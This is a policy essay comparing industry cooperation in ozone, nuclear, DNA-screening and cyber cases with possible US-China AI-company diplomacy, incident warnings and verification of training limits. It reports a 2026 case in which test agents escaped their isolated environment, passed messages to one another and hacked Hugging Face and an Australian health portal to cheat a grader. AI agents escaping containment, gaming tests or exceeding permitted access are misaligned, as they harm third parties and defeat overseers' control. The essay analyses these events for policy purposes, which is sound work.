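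In 1985 British scientists reported the "ozone hole" over Antarctica. The next year, DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tested. The managers of DuPont's CFC business expected strict American regulation. US manufacturers had already lost an estimated 20% of the global market because of an earlier American ban on CFCs in aerosols, while European producers kept selling. An international limit would bind the Europeans too, and it would create a market for substitutes, which DuPont expected to sell at 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs and which few competitors could make.

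DuPont announced in September 1986 that it supported international limits on CFCs. According to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, this broke the industry's united front. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production over about a decade and to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Smith (1998) argues that companies such as DuPont may have made the treaty possible, because governments might not have signed without assurance that substitutes existed or could be developed.

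It is still disputed whether substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals came before or after regulation. A common account is that DuPont already had alternatives and wanted a treaty so that it could sell them. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) tested this by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 potential substitutes. Few appeared before the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. Afterward, patents rose by 400% and articles by 500% compared with similar molecules unrelated to ozone. A different statistical method gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%.

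Dugoua found that patent filings climbed gradually after governments signed. If companies had been hiding finished inventions until then, filings should have jumped at once.

The two accounts differ less than they appear to. DuPont's chemists had identified several candidate molecules by the late 1970s, but all were either too toxic or too expensive. The company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation had faded and customers had no reason to pay more. Falkner notes that it revived the programme in 1986, before the treaty. Chemists therefore knew the molecules before the regulation, but companies would fund the research needed to turn them into usable products only when they expected governments to act. Because patents follow research by a year or two, it is hard to separate the effect of the treaty from the effect of expecting one.

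DuPont's obvious commercial interest made other producers suspicious. European companies feared that it had secretly made a breakthrough, and they accepted limits only reluctantly. After the treaty, however, producers all needed to know whether the substitutes were poisonous or harmful to the environment. In late 1987 and early 1988, 13 producers from around the world set up joint programmes to test them, while still competing fiercely to make and sell them.

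DuPont had become the treaty's most useful corporate supporter, but not a consistent one. Greenpeace's critical study *Du Pont* points out that the company told Congress in 1987 that no immediate crisis called for the United States to act alone. DuPont later defended some substitutes that also damaged the ozone layer, though less. Companies in developing countries mostly lacked the technology to make the new chemicals, and their governments objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. Richer countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help developing countries, but did not require companies to license their technology.

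By 2018 the Montreal Protocol had halted 99% of world production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). Dugoua attributes this to a series of binding agreements, each modest enough for industry to accept, which pushed companies to do research that made the next, stricter agreement cheaper to comply with.

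### Nuclear operators after Chernobyl

Nuclear operators worked together because they feared one another's accidents, not to gain a new product. American and Soviet officials exchanged information on reactor safety during the Cold War, but stopped after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, according to *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*, a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Discussions restarted after a summit in 1985, and a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986.

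Nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on 15 May 1989. The *Los Angeles Times*' *P.M. Briefing* reported that day that, according to the organisers, nearly all of the 150 bodies running nuclear plants, in 31 countries, had come to sign its charter. The founders modelled WANO on an institute that American utilities had set up in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. WANO has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo and a coordinating office in London.

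In the first project of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, operating staff from every nuclear plant in the Soviet Union visited plants in the West within two years, and Western staff visited every Soviet plant. *The Hatch-Smolensk exchange* describes a similar exchange in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, between a plant in the US state of Georgia and a Russian plant with three Chernobyl-type reactors. The American team included the managers responsible for operations, maintenance and training.

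Governments also cooperated. *Final Trip Report on Inspector Exchange with the USSR*, by Callan and Brochman, reported that American inspectors spent seven weeks with Soviet regulators in Moscow, Kiev and Zaporizhzhia in the summer of 1989. Operators had the advantage of being able to reach every plant and talk frankly without a regulator in the room.

WANO's main tool is the peer review. A team of 15 to 20 specialists from several countries spends two or three weeks at a plant and compares it with the industry's best practice. The team doesn't check whether the plant obeys national law. It gives its report to the operator, not the public. Ingemar Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, told World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* that operators would be less open about their weaknesses if regulators or the public could read the results. Members also send in reports of failures and near misses, which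 all other members can read.

Operators believe in the system largely because they would all suffer from another disaster. Engkvist called them "hostages of each other". After the Fukushima accident of 2011, for example, Germany decided to close reactors that had nothing wrong with them. Members therefore have good reason to share useful lessons with foreign operators.

This common interest did not make every member do its share. According to *WANO's Contribution to Safe Nuclear Power Development* (Mitchell, 2019), members at first limited WANO to sharing operating experience. WANO dates its first peer review to 1992, at Paks in Hungary, and the last plants did not have one until 2009. According to *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2011), a talk given five months after the Fukushima accident, WANO wanted to review each plant every six years, but 21 were overdue, some with gaps of 10 to 13 years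 between reviews. The talk also noted that about 30 reactors never reported incidents, and that 62% of the most important incidents of 2010 were directly related to lessons the industry had already documented.

WANO had also dealt mostly with how people run plants and had not addressed reactor design. After Fukushima, its chairman, Laurent Stricker, admitted that it had not yet taken up lessons about design and that the industry had been overconfident, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011).

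The members then agreed to reviews every four years, some coverage of design, and sanctions for those that did not comply. According to Regaldo, WANO's staff grew from 150 in 2010 to more than 400 by about 2015. In 2012 WANO, a network built by operators, also signed a new agreement with the IAEA, an organisation of states. The two bodies exchange reviewers and some information under the agreement, which also gives WANO access to the IAEA's database of incidents. Stricker said in the IAEA's announcement that Fukushima had shown the need for closer ties.

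That became clearer when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant. Engkvist stayed in contact with both the Ukrainian and the Russian operator, but said that WANO could not negotiate with nations and relied on the IAEA to seek a protection zone around the plant. WANO did not split, but its board moved Ukraine's main operator from the Moscow centre to the Paris one, as Interfax-Ukraine reported in *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The closed Chernobyl plant also asked to move, and complained in *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* that the Moscow centre had not condemned Russia's actions.

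WANO also connects American and Chinese companies, since every commercial nuclear operator belongs to it. An executive from China General Nuclear and an American executive both served on the commission that designed WANO's reforms after Fukushima. The US government added China General Nuclear to the Entity List in 2019 but did not push it out of WANO.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone with the right skills could buy the genes of a dangerous virus from a company that makes DNA to order, then try to assemble the virus. The company can refuse a suspicious order, but the customer may go to a competitor.

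In 2009 five gene synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen orders in the same way. They had about 80% of the world's capacity, according to the consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Members check who the customer is and compare the ordered sequence with a shared database of regulated pathogens. They keep records, and they refuse and report dangerous orders.

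The scheme has included Chinese production from the start. GenScript, a founding member, began in New Jersey but does much of its manufacturing in Nanjing, and its shares trade in Hong Kong. BGI Bio-Solutions, the gene-synthesis arm of the Chinese genomics group BGI, had joined by April 2017 (International Gene Synthesis Consortium, 2017). The US government has since put several other BGI companies on its Entity List.

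The companies could act across borders and before legislators did. They already received the orders, so they needed no new power to inspect anyone. In 2010 the US health department issued voluntary guidance that recommended screening customers and sequences. China has mainly relied on rules that sort known pathogens into four danger classes. Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025) argue in *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening* that these rules are under strain because laboratories can now make genes and microbes that fit no existing class. They want China to develop new tools, and note that screening began in the United States. At least one Chinese supplier had joined an international screening scheme eight years before the paper appeared.

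The consortium admits applicants only after they show that they can screen orders, which is more than the Seoul AI commitments of 2024 required of their signatories. But it does not test members again after they join, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). The consortium had 23 members by then. A supplier that stays outside can save the cost of screening and take the orders that members refuse. The consortium cannot stop this, since only governments can require every supplier to screen.

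### Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention

In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked governments to negotiate a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would protect civilians from state cyberattacks in peacetime. States would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure, and to report software flaws to the makers instead of keeping them as weapons. An independent body would investigate attacks and publish evidence of who was responsible. Smith compared this body to the IAEA, and OpenAI made the same comparison for its own proposed body nine years later.

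Smith also wanted technology companies to be neutral, like Switzerland. In April 2018, 34 of them signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising to protect customers everywhere and not to help any government attack innocent civilians or businesses. The signatories included Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco and Nokia, but not Apple, Amazon or Google. None of the 34 was Chinese or Russian. More than 100 companies joined later.

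Microsoft could offer governments an unusually wide view of cyberattacks because hackers target its software in nearly every country. It can also repair a flaw for all of its customers at once. It was less convincing as a neutral party because it sells software and services to the American armed forces.

Governments did not negotiate the treaty. The nearest result was another pledge, the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which President Emmanuel Macron launched in November 2018 (he reused the name for AI in 2026). Hundreds of companies and dozens of governments supported it, but China and Russia did not, and the United States did not join until 2021. Experts from all three countries had already agreed at the UN in 2015 that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Governments therefore had a rule before Smith spoke but no way to make one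 another obey it, and promises by companies on one side could not provide one.

### What AI has in common with these cases

| Case | What AI shares with it | What AI lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pugwash and Dartmouth | Experts who know officials and can discuss ideas early | Independence from business, since many of the best-informed experts work for competing companies |
| Chemical weapons ban | Private companies that hold both the knowledge and the trade secrets | A banned product with few commercial uses, and materials that inspectors can measure |
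| Ozone treaty | A few leading producers, and safety research that companies may not fund without regulation | A safer substitute that would earn the producers more |
| WANO | Fear that one company's accident will harm the whole industry | Members that do not compete with their foreign counterparts |
| DNA screening | Suppliers in both countries, and customers who might misuse the product | Control over every use, because nobody can screen the users of a downloaded model |
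| Digital Geneva Convention | Companies that find and repair the flaws that states exploit | Even a non-binding rule on AI development that both governments have accepted |

WANO is the most attractive model for AI companies, and its incident reports resemble the AI incident warnings that Washington and Beijing have discussed. Good safety practice is worth a lot of money to a nuclear plant. The World Nuclear Association quotes the head of the American operators' institute as saying that a typical US plant ran at 63% of its capacity in the early 1980s and at 91% by 2010, with far fewer automatic shutdowns. An American utility could still share that knowledge freely with the Smolensk plant in Russia because the two would never sell electricity to the same customer. But OpenAI and Alibaba compete for customers, and a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it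 a better product.

It is also uncertain whether AI companies depend on one another's safety in the same way. A serious accident at one laboratory might turn the public and governments against them all, as Fukushima turned Germany against nuclear power, or it might equally send that laboratory's customers to its rivals. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 alarmed the whole industry but did not stop other companies from selling AI agents.

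The chemical and ozone cases suggest that competitors can cooperate if they separate safety information from information about how they make their products. CFC producers pooled their toxicity tests but kept their manufacturing methods secret. Chemical companies let inspectors confirm that they were not making weapons, also without disclosing their methods. Both arrangements worked because a company could show that a chemical was harmless or absent while revealing little about how it made its products.

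AI developers would find this separation much harder. A laboratory that explains how its agents escaped from a test also explains how to break into a computer. Sharing tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons carries a similar risk, and an army would value methods that keep a model obedient under pressure. The DNA companies have a milder version of this problem. Their database lists dangerous sequences, but it does not make a company better at producing DNA.

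AI companies could share some safety knowledge as easily as nuclear operators do. They could compare how they rehearse shutting down a model, who may order a shutdown, how staff report near misses and what access outside evaluators get. None of this would help a competitor much or give an army a weapon. The World Association of Nuclear Operators began with similar topics and left out reactor design. This kept cooperation simple but left its members less prepared for Fukushima.

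## Whether private diplomacy can complement agreements between states

AI companies could compare shutdown drills with their Chinese counterparts as safely as nuclear operators once compared theirs with Soviet plants. It is less obvious that such contact would help the two governments reach agreements on more dangerous matters. The case that it would rests on four premises:

1. AI companies know things that governments need to know.
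2. Companies can pass this knowledge to people in the other country in a form that those people will believe.
3. The two governments can turn the knowledge into policy.
4. The contact does not leak dangerous abilities or undercut official positions.

### What OpenAI knew about its agents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of whether companies have knowledge that governments need. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how it happened. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents ran on isolated virtual computers without internet access, and with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. They could install software through an internal server, where they discovered they could leave one another messages. They then exploited flaws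 in the server to reach the internet.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and agents stuck on these looked for answers elsewhere. Between 10 and 13 July, they used exposed login credentials and previously unknown flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Most of them already had the hidden codes by then, but they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found them.

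Hugging Face could see an intruder on its servers, but only OpenAI had records showing that the intruder was a group of agents cheating on a test. A government would badly want to know that before deciding how to respond.

But OpenAI learned of it late. One of its teams noticed the messages and the internet access in May, yet the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what the agents were doing. An alert on 19 July started the investigation that uncovered the attack. OpenAI took even longer to find an earlier break-in. On 18 June, one of its agents got into an Australian government portal for health statistics while researching public spending on medicine. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and the Australian government had not noticed it either.

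Companies therefore seem better at explaining an incident afterwards than at warning of it in time. Governments also know some things that companies do not. Asia Society points out that the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024. Anthropic could not judge by itself whether an answer about weapons design was dangerously accurate.

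### What Chinese listeners could check

Some of what a company tells others is easy to believe because they can test it. OpenAI thinks its agents learned to leave one another messages because it had trained models to work in teams. Alibaba could look for the same habit in its own agents without trusting OpenAI. A security engineer can confirm a software flaw by reproducing it.

Claims about intentions are harder to check. OpenAI would call the attack an accident whether or not it was one. METR and another American research group, Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour independently, but a Chinese ministry might not accept investigators who relied on OpenAI for access.

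Even technical findings can become part of the dispute between China and the United States. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's model Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using it. Companies can credibly share results that the other side can reproduce. Their promises are harder to believe because, as the game on trust and detection illustrated, a dishonest company would make the same promises as an honest one.

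### What the governments can do with the knowledge

The governments have at least agreed on a channel for incident warnings. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed on 26 September that China had accepted both this channel and the AI dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But nearly two months later, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that they had not yet settled the details of the incident channel.

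Asia Society had warned that leaders' endorsement without institutions to follow it up produces "a channel, not a process". It expected a workable arrangement to take at least one to two years. Because of the expertise-authority gap, a company's finding has to pass through several offices before anyone can act on it. The dialogue is also part of the trade consultations, and trade officials are not the obvious people to receive evidence about runaway agents.

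Limits on AI also face a political obstacle. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump repeated his opposition to global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Better information from companies could improve a warning procedure that both governments already want. It is much less likely to produce a limit that one of them has rejected, unless it changes that government's view of the danger.

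### What the contact could leak

US agencies accusing Chinese companies of distillation said the companies had extracted "billions of tokens" (small units of text) from American models since at least late 2024, possibly with the Chinese government's awareness (The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). If the agencies are right, the companies learned a great deal by using the models. Nobody has reported a comparable loss from an unofficial meeting, but the request for Mythos in Singapore shows that a participant may try to obtain American technology at one. A researcher could also reveal things in conversation that a model's answers do not, such as where the model's safeguards are weakest.

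OpenAI's conduct after the July attack suggests a fairly safe way to share such knowledge. It first reported the flaws to the server software's maker, then published a technical report in late August. Chinese researchers could read the report at the same time as everyone else, and nobody had to explain an attack method privately. This approach is too slow for an emergency, and it is safe only if people have repaired the flaws before the report appears.

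### Accountability, mixed signals and delay

Voters can remove a president who strikes a bad bargain with China, but not a chief executive such as Sam Altman. A company's commercial interests may also differ from the public's, and foreigners may mistake its opinions for national policy. Defenders of private diplomacy can answer that a company does not make decisions for the state by passing on facts.

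That answer is incomplete, because choosing which facts to pass on, and when, is a kind of power. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to tell his government about the health portal incident. According to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*, OpenAI had initially chosen not to disclose some other incidents. The answer would be more convincing if the law required companies to report serious incidents, and if companies told their own governments whom they met abroad and what they said.

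Critics also fear that Beijing could play companies off against Washington. Chinese officials could praise Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls for cooperation and ask why Washington refuses what its own industry wants. They could also delay a concession to American diplomats in the hope that the companies' lobbying would get them better terms.

Official signals are hardly clearer, however. Twelve days before he proposed the notification mechanism, Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter". Xiao finds contradictions on both sides and notes that Beijing asks for substantive technical talks but has not publicly said what it wants from them. A company can limit the confusion by briefing American officials beforehand and refusing to discuss chips or sanctions. This makes the company less independent, since Chinese participants who know about the briefing will treat it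 as Washington's messenger.

A third worry is that voluntary talks will become an excuse for having no agreement. A government that dislikes binding rules can point to frequent meetings as proof that it takes the risks seriously. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the proposed alert system was easy to achieve but that little would change "in terms of actually dialling back competition".

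But cancelling the talks would not bring a treaty closer. In ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University says a formal agreement might be nearly impossible. She says Trump and Xi needed only to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Talks are more likely to be an excuse if they keep producing only statements of concern. If they produce a test, a working device or a draft rule, officials will have something to use when the politics change.

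### Dividing the work

The replies to these objections all depend on companies staying out of decisions that belong to governments. The table divides five tasks on that basis.

| Task | What companies can do alone | What they can prepare | What only states can bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Monitor their agents, tell the victim, tell the makers of flawed software | A standard report, grades of severity, a list of contacts | A duty to report at home and a promise to warn the other government |
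| Shared tests | Test their own models and publish the harmless tests | Methods that give the same result in both countries | Compulsory testing before release; any exchange of secret tests |
| Verification tools | Build prototypes and try them in their own data centres | Designs that engineers from both countries have tried to defeat | Inspectors' right of entry; the search for undeclared sites |
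| Limits on deployment | Delay or restrict a release | Danger thresholds and plans for withdrawing a model | A ban that covers every developer; limits on military use |
| Limits on training | Stop their own training runs | A common way to count computing operations | A ceiling with penalties in both countries |

Companies can help most with incident warnings, because the first person able to send one will usually work for a company. They can also help a lot with shared tests. Laboratories in both countries could run the same test on an open-weight model and compare results, without either side handing over its own model. Chinese developers publish many open-weight models, so Americans can already test Chinese work far more easily than Chinese researchers can test Claude or GPT.

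A company can control the deployment of only its own products. If OpenAI cancels a release, a competitor can still publish similar weights, and no developer can promise how an army will behave. Only Trump and Xi could reach the vague understanding on military decisions that Rediff reported from Shenzhen.

### How inspectors would check a limit on training

A limit on training needs the most help from states, because each country would have to believe that the other was not secretly training a larger model. One advantage for inspectors is that frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a small number of factories.

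*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations in total, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. By the paper's figures, DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations for R1, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale.

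Inspectors would work through four steps:

1. Find the existing chips. Owners declare them, and governments compare the declarations with sales records, electricity use, intelligence and reports from whistleblowers.
2. Track new chips from the factory to the data centre, so that smugglers cannot supply a secret site.
3. Bring every large group of chips under monitoring. The draft forbids groups with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored sites.
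4. Establish whether the monitored chips are training a new model or running an existing one.

If each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about half its top speed at low precision, 16 of them would pass 10^22 operations in about a week but need roughly two years to reach 10^24. A small hidden group within the 16-chip limit could therefore escape the monitoring rule fairly easily but would struggle to break the ban.

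IFP describes four ways to do the last step while protecting the company's secrets.

| Method | How it works | What the company would open | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | Devices in the data centre record signals such as power use, which show roughly what kind of work the chips are doing | Its electrical equipment | Some training looks like ordinary use |
| Chip mechanisms | Secure hardware inside a chip confirms how its owner has used it | The chips themselves | Owners may tamper with the chip, and the other side may suspect a backdoor |
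| Spot checks | A system automatically repeats a small sample of the work to see whether the results match | Protected records of its computing work | It cannot sample chips that nobody declared |
| AI inspectors | A trusted AI system reads confidential records, gives a minimal answer such as "no breach", and then has its memory wiped | Records, code and data, to the AI system only | Both sides must trust the same system |

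Metering is getting weaker because a model trained with reinforcement learning spends a large part of its training time producing answers, much as it does for customers.

Spot checks are more likely to catch cheating the longer it continues. Suppose a company hides a forbidden run of 300 recorded pieces among its declared work, and inspectors repeat 1% of all pieces at random. If every check is reliable, the chance that they catch at least one forbidden piece is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. For a run of 30 pieces, the chance is 26%.

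None of these methods is ready, and IFP notes that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on them. Until the methods improve, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Companies would also have to reveal where their data centres are, how many chips each one holds, and enough about their work for inspectors to distinguish training AI models from using them. Inspectors at Anthropic might report to Beijing, and those at Alibaba to Washington. Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could leak sensitive information, which was also the main worry of chemical companies in the 1990s.

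Two problems remain even if every company admits inspectors. Inspectors at declared sites learn nothing about undeclared ones, so both governments would still rely on their intelligence agencies. A fixed limit on training compute also becomes less effective over time, because better methods let developers train a more capable model with the same amount of compute. The draft therefore restricts some research too, which is much harder to detect than a data centre.

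### If the victim had been Chinese

Suppose OpenAI's agents had searched for their answers on ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing platform, and broken into it on the same dates. Suppose also that the incident channel agreed in September had already existed in July.

Alibaba's engineers would have seen an intruder using stolen credentials. In the real attack, the agents also worked through other people's accounts on outside cloud services, so the traffic would probably have looked American without pointing to OpenAI. Chinese rules would have required Alibaba to report a serious intrusion to the authorities within hours. In October 2025, those authorities had accused the US National Security Agency of hacking China's national time service, and they might well have suspected it again. Xiao warns that distrustful governments may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure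 from an attack.

Nobody in the United States could have corrected them yet. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the real attack until 20 July, ten days after the agents first obtained Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face's announcement of the intrusion on 16 July probably made the connection easier. If Alibaba had kept quiet, OpenAI might have taken longer.

| Stage | Official channel only | Company channel as well | Where the warning could fail |
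|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Beijing can ask Washington, which knows nothing | Alibaba can ask American laboratories whether the agents are theirs | Alibaba assumes the intruders are human, or officials forbid it to ask |
| OpenAI makes the connection | OpenAI tells a US agency | OpenAI also tells Alibaba's security team | OpenAI delays or contacts the wrong office |
| The warning crosses the border | Washington decides whether the incident is serious enough, then contacts Beijing | Alibaba reports what OpenAI told it | The governments have no agreed threshold, or nobody answers |
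| Beijing decides how to respond | It has Washington's word | It also has technical details that Alibaba has checked | The two accounts conflict, or Beijing believes neither |

The company channel would be most useful for stopping the damage. OpenAI could tell Alibaba which accounts the agents had used and which flaws they had exploited, and Alibaba's engineers could act on this within hours. Sending the same facts through a US agency, the Treasury and a Chinese ministry would take longer, and officials might remove some of the technical detail.

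The official channel would be most useful for preventing retaliation. Only the US government can assure Beijing that it did not order the attack. It would have to do so quickly, because Alibaba must report a flaw in its own product to the industry ministry within two days. If OpenAI warned Alibaba without telling Washington, Chinese officials could soon be questioning American diplomats who had never heard of the attack. OpenAI would therefore have to warn Alibaba and Washington at the same time.

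Some of the failures in the table have already happened. OpenAI discovered the Australian break-in on 11 August but waited 30 days before emailing a public mailbox that researchers use to report software flaws. The agency that received the email took another five days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence. Albanese later ordered an urgent review and sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the police, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. A warning to China would face more obstacles, since Australia is a close American ally and OpenAI has no legal or political reason to avoid Australian officials.

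Official channels have failed too. According to The Straits Times, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. If official channels failed that way again, a call between two security teams might be the only contact left.

A question from Alibaba before 20 July could have saved the most time, but only if OpenAI had searched its records at once. The actual events give little reason to expect that, since OpenAI began investigating in response to its own alert, three days after Hugging Face's public announcement. A company cannot warn anyone until it knows there is a problem, so better monitoring inside OpenAI would have helped a Chinese victim more than either kind of diplomacy.

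Alibaba would at least have had the tools to defend itself. Hugging Face's staff used an open Chinese model from Zhipu in their defence, Fortune (2026) reported. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity and begun repairs before the two companies made contact. Xiao cites the Chinese model's role as a sign that international cooperation is important. But Hugging Face only had to download the model, so this is better evidence for the value of open weights than of talks.

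### Proposals for the official dialogue

Chinese scholars have mostly proposed starting with warnings. Xiao suggests emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis system. Xiao also suggests a joint technical group that would meet regularly to compare tests and incident reports, and wants both governments to avoid new sanctions just before talks and to let scientists meet in third countries. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao said the governments should name the responsible departments and clarify which incidents require a warning. Zhou Bo asked for clear conditions for making contact. All three work at the same Tsinghua centre, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a Chinese consensus than if they worked at different institutions.

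IFP would also use the dialogue for other work, including its proposed joint guidelines on rapid capability gains. These might resemble the guidelines it plans for the United States, which would set thresholds of unacceptable risk, specify how much human oversight automated research needs, and include commitments to act when a model reaches a given level. A company that crossed a threshold would move staff and computing power from automated AI research to safety work or to wider use of existing models. This would be narrower than a general pause and perhaps easier for both governments to accept.

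To make verification possible, IFP proposes a consortium of companies, philanthropists and the US government, with CAISI as co-leader. It would lend expensive hardware to researchers, build a fully verifiable data centre, and run contests in which teams sign a mock agreement and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching a cheat. Chinese engineers would need a chance to attack the same designs before Beijing could rely on them, and unofficial technical meetings could provide that chance if the designs were public. But in the same document that offers joint guidelines, IFP also recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the American lead, and Chinese officials would see both.

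Scher and colleagues go furthest, proposing that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce the training limits and be the first members of its executive council. The plan includes other countries because a Chinese company might catch up after only about six months if the United States paused alone, and someone else might catch up after a couple of years if both countries paused. They propose reaching the final agreement in stages and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

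The official agenda that Bessent described on 10 November is closest to what the Chinese scholars want. The account of his speech in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) does not mention verifying limits on training. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
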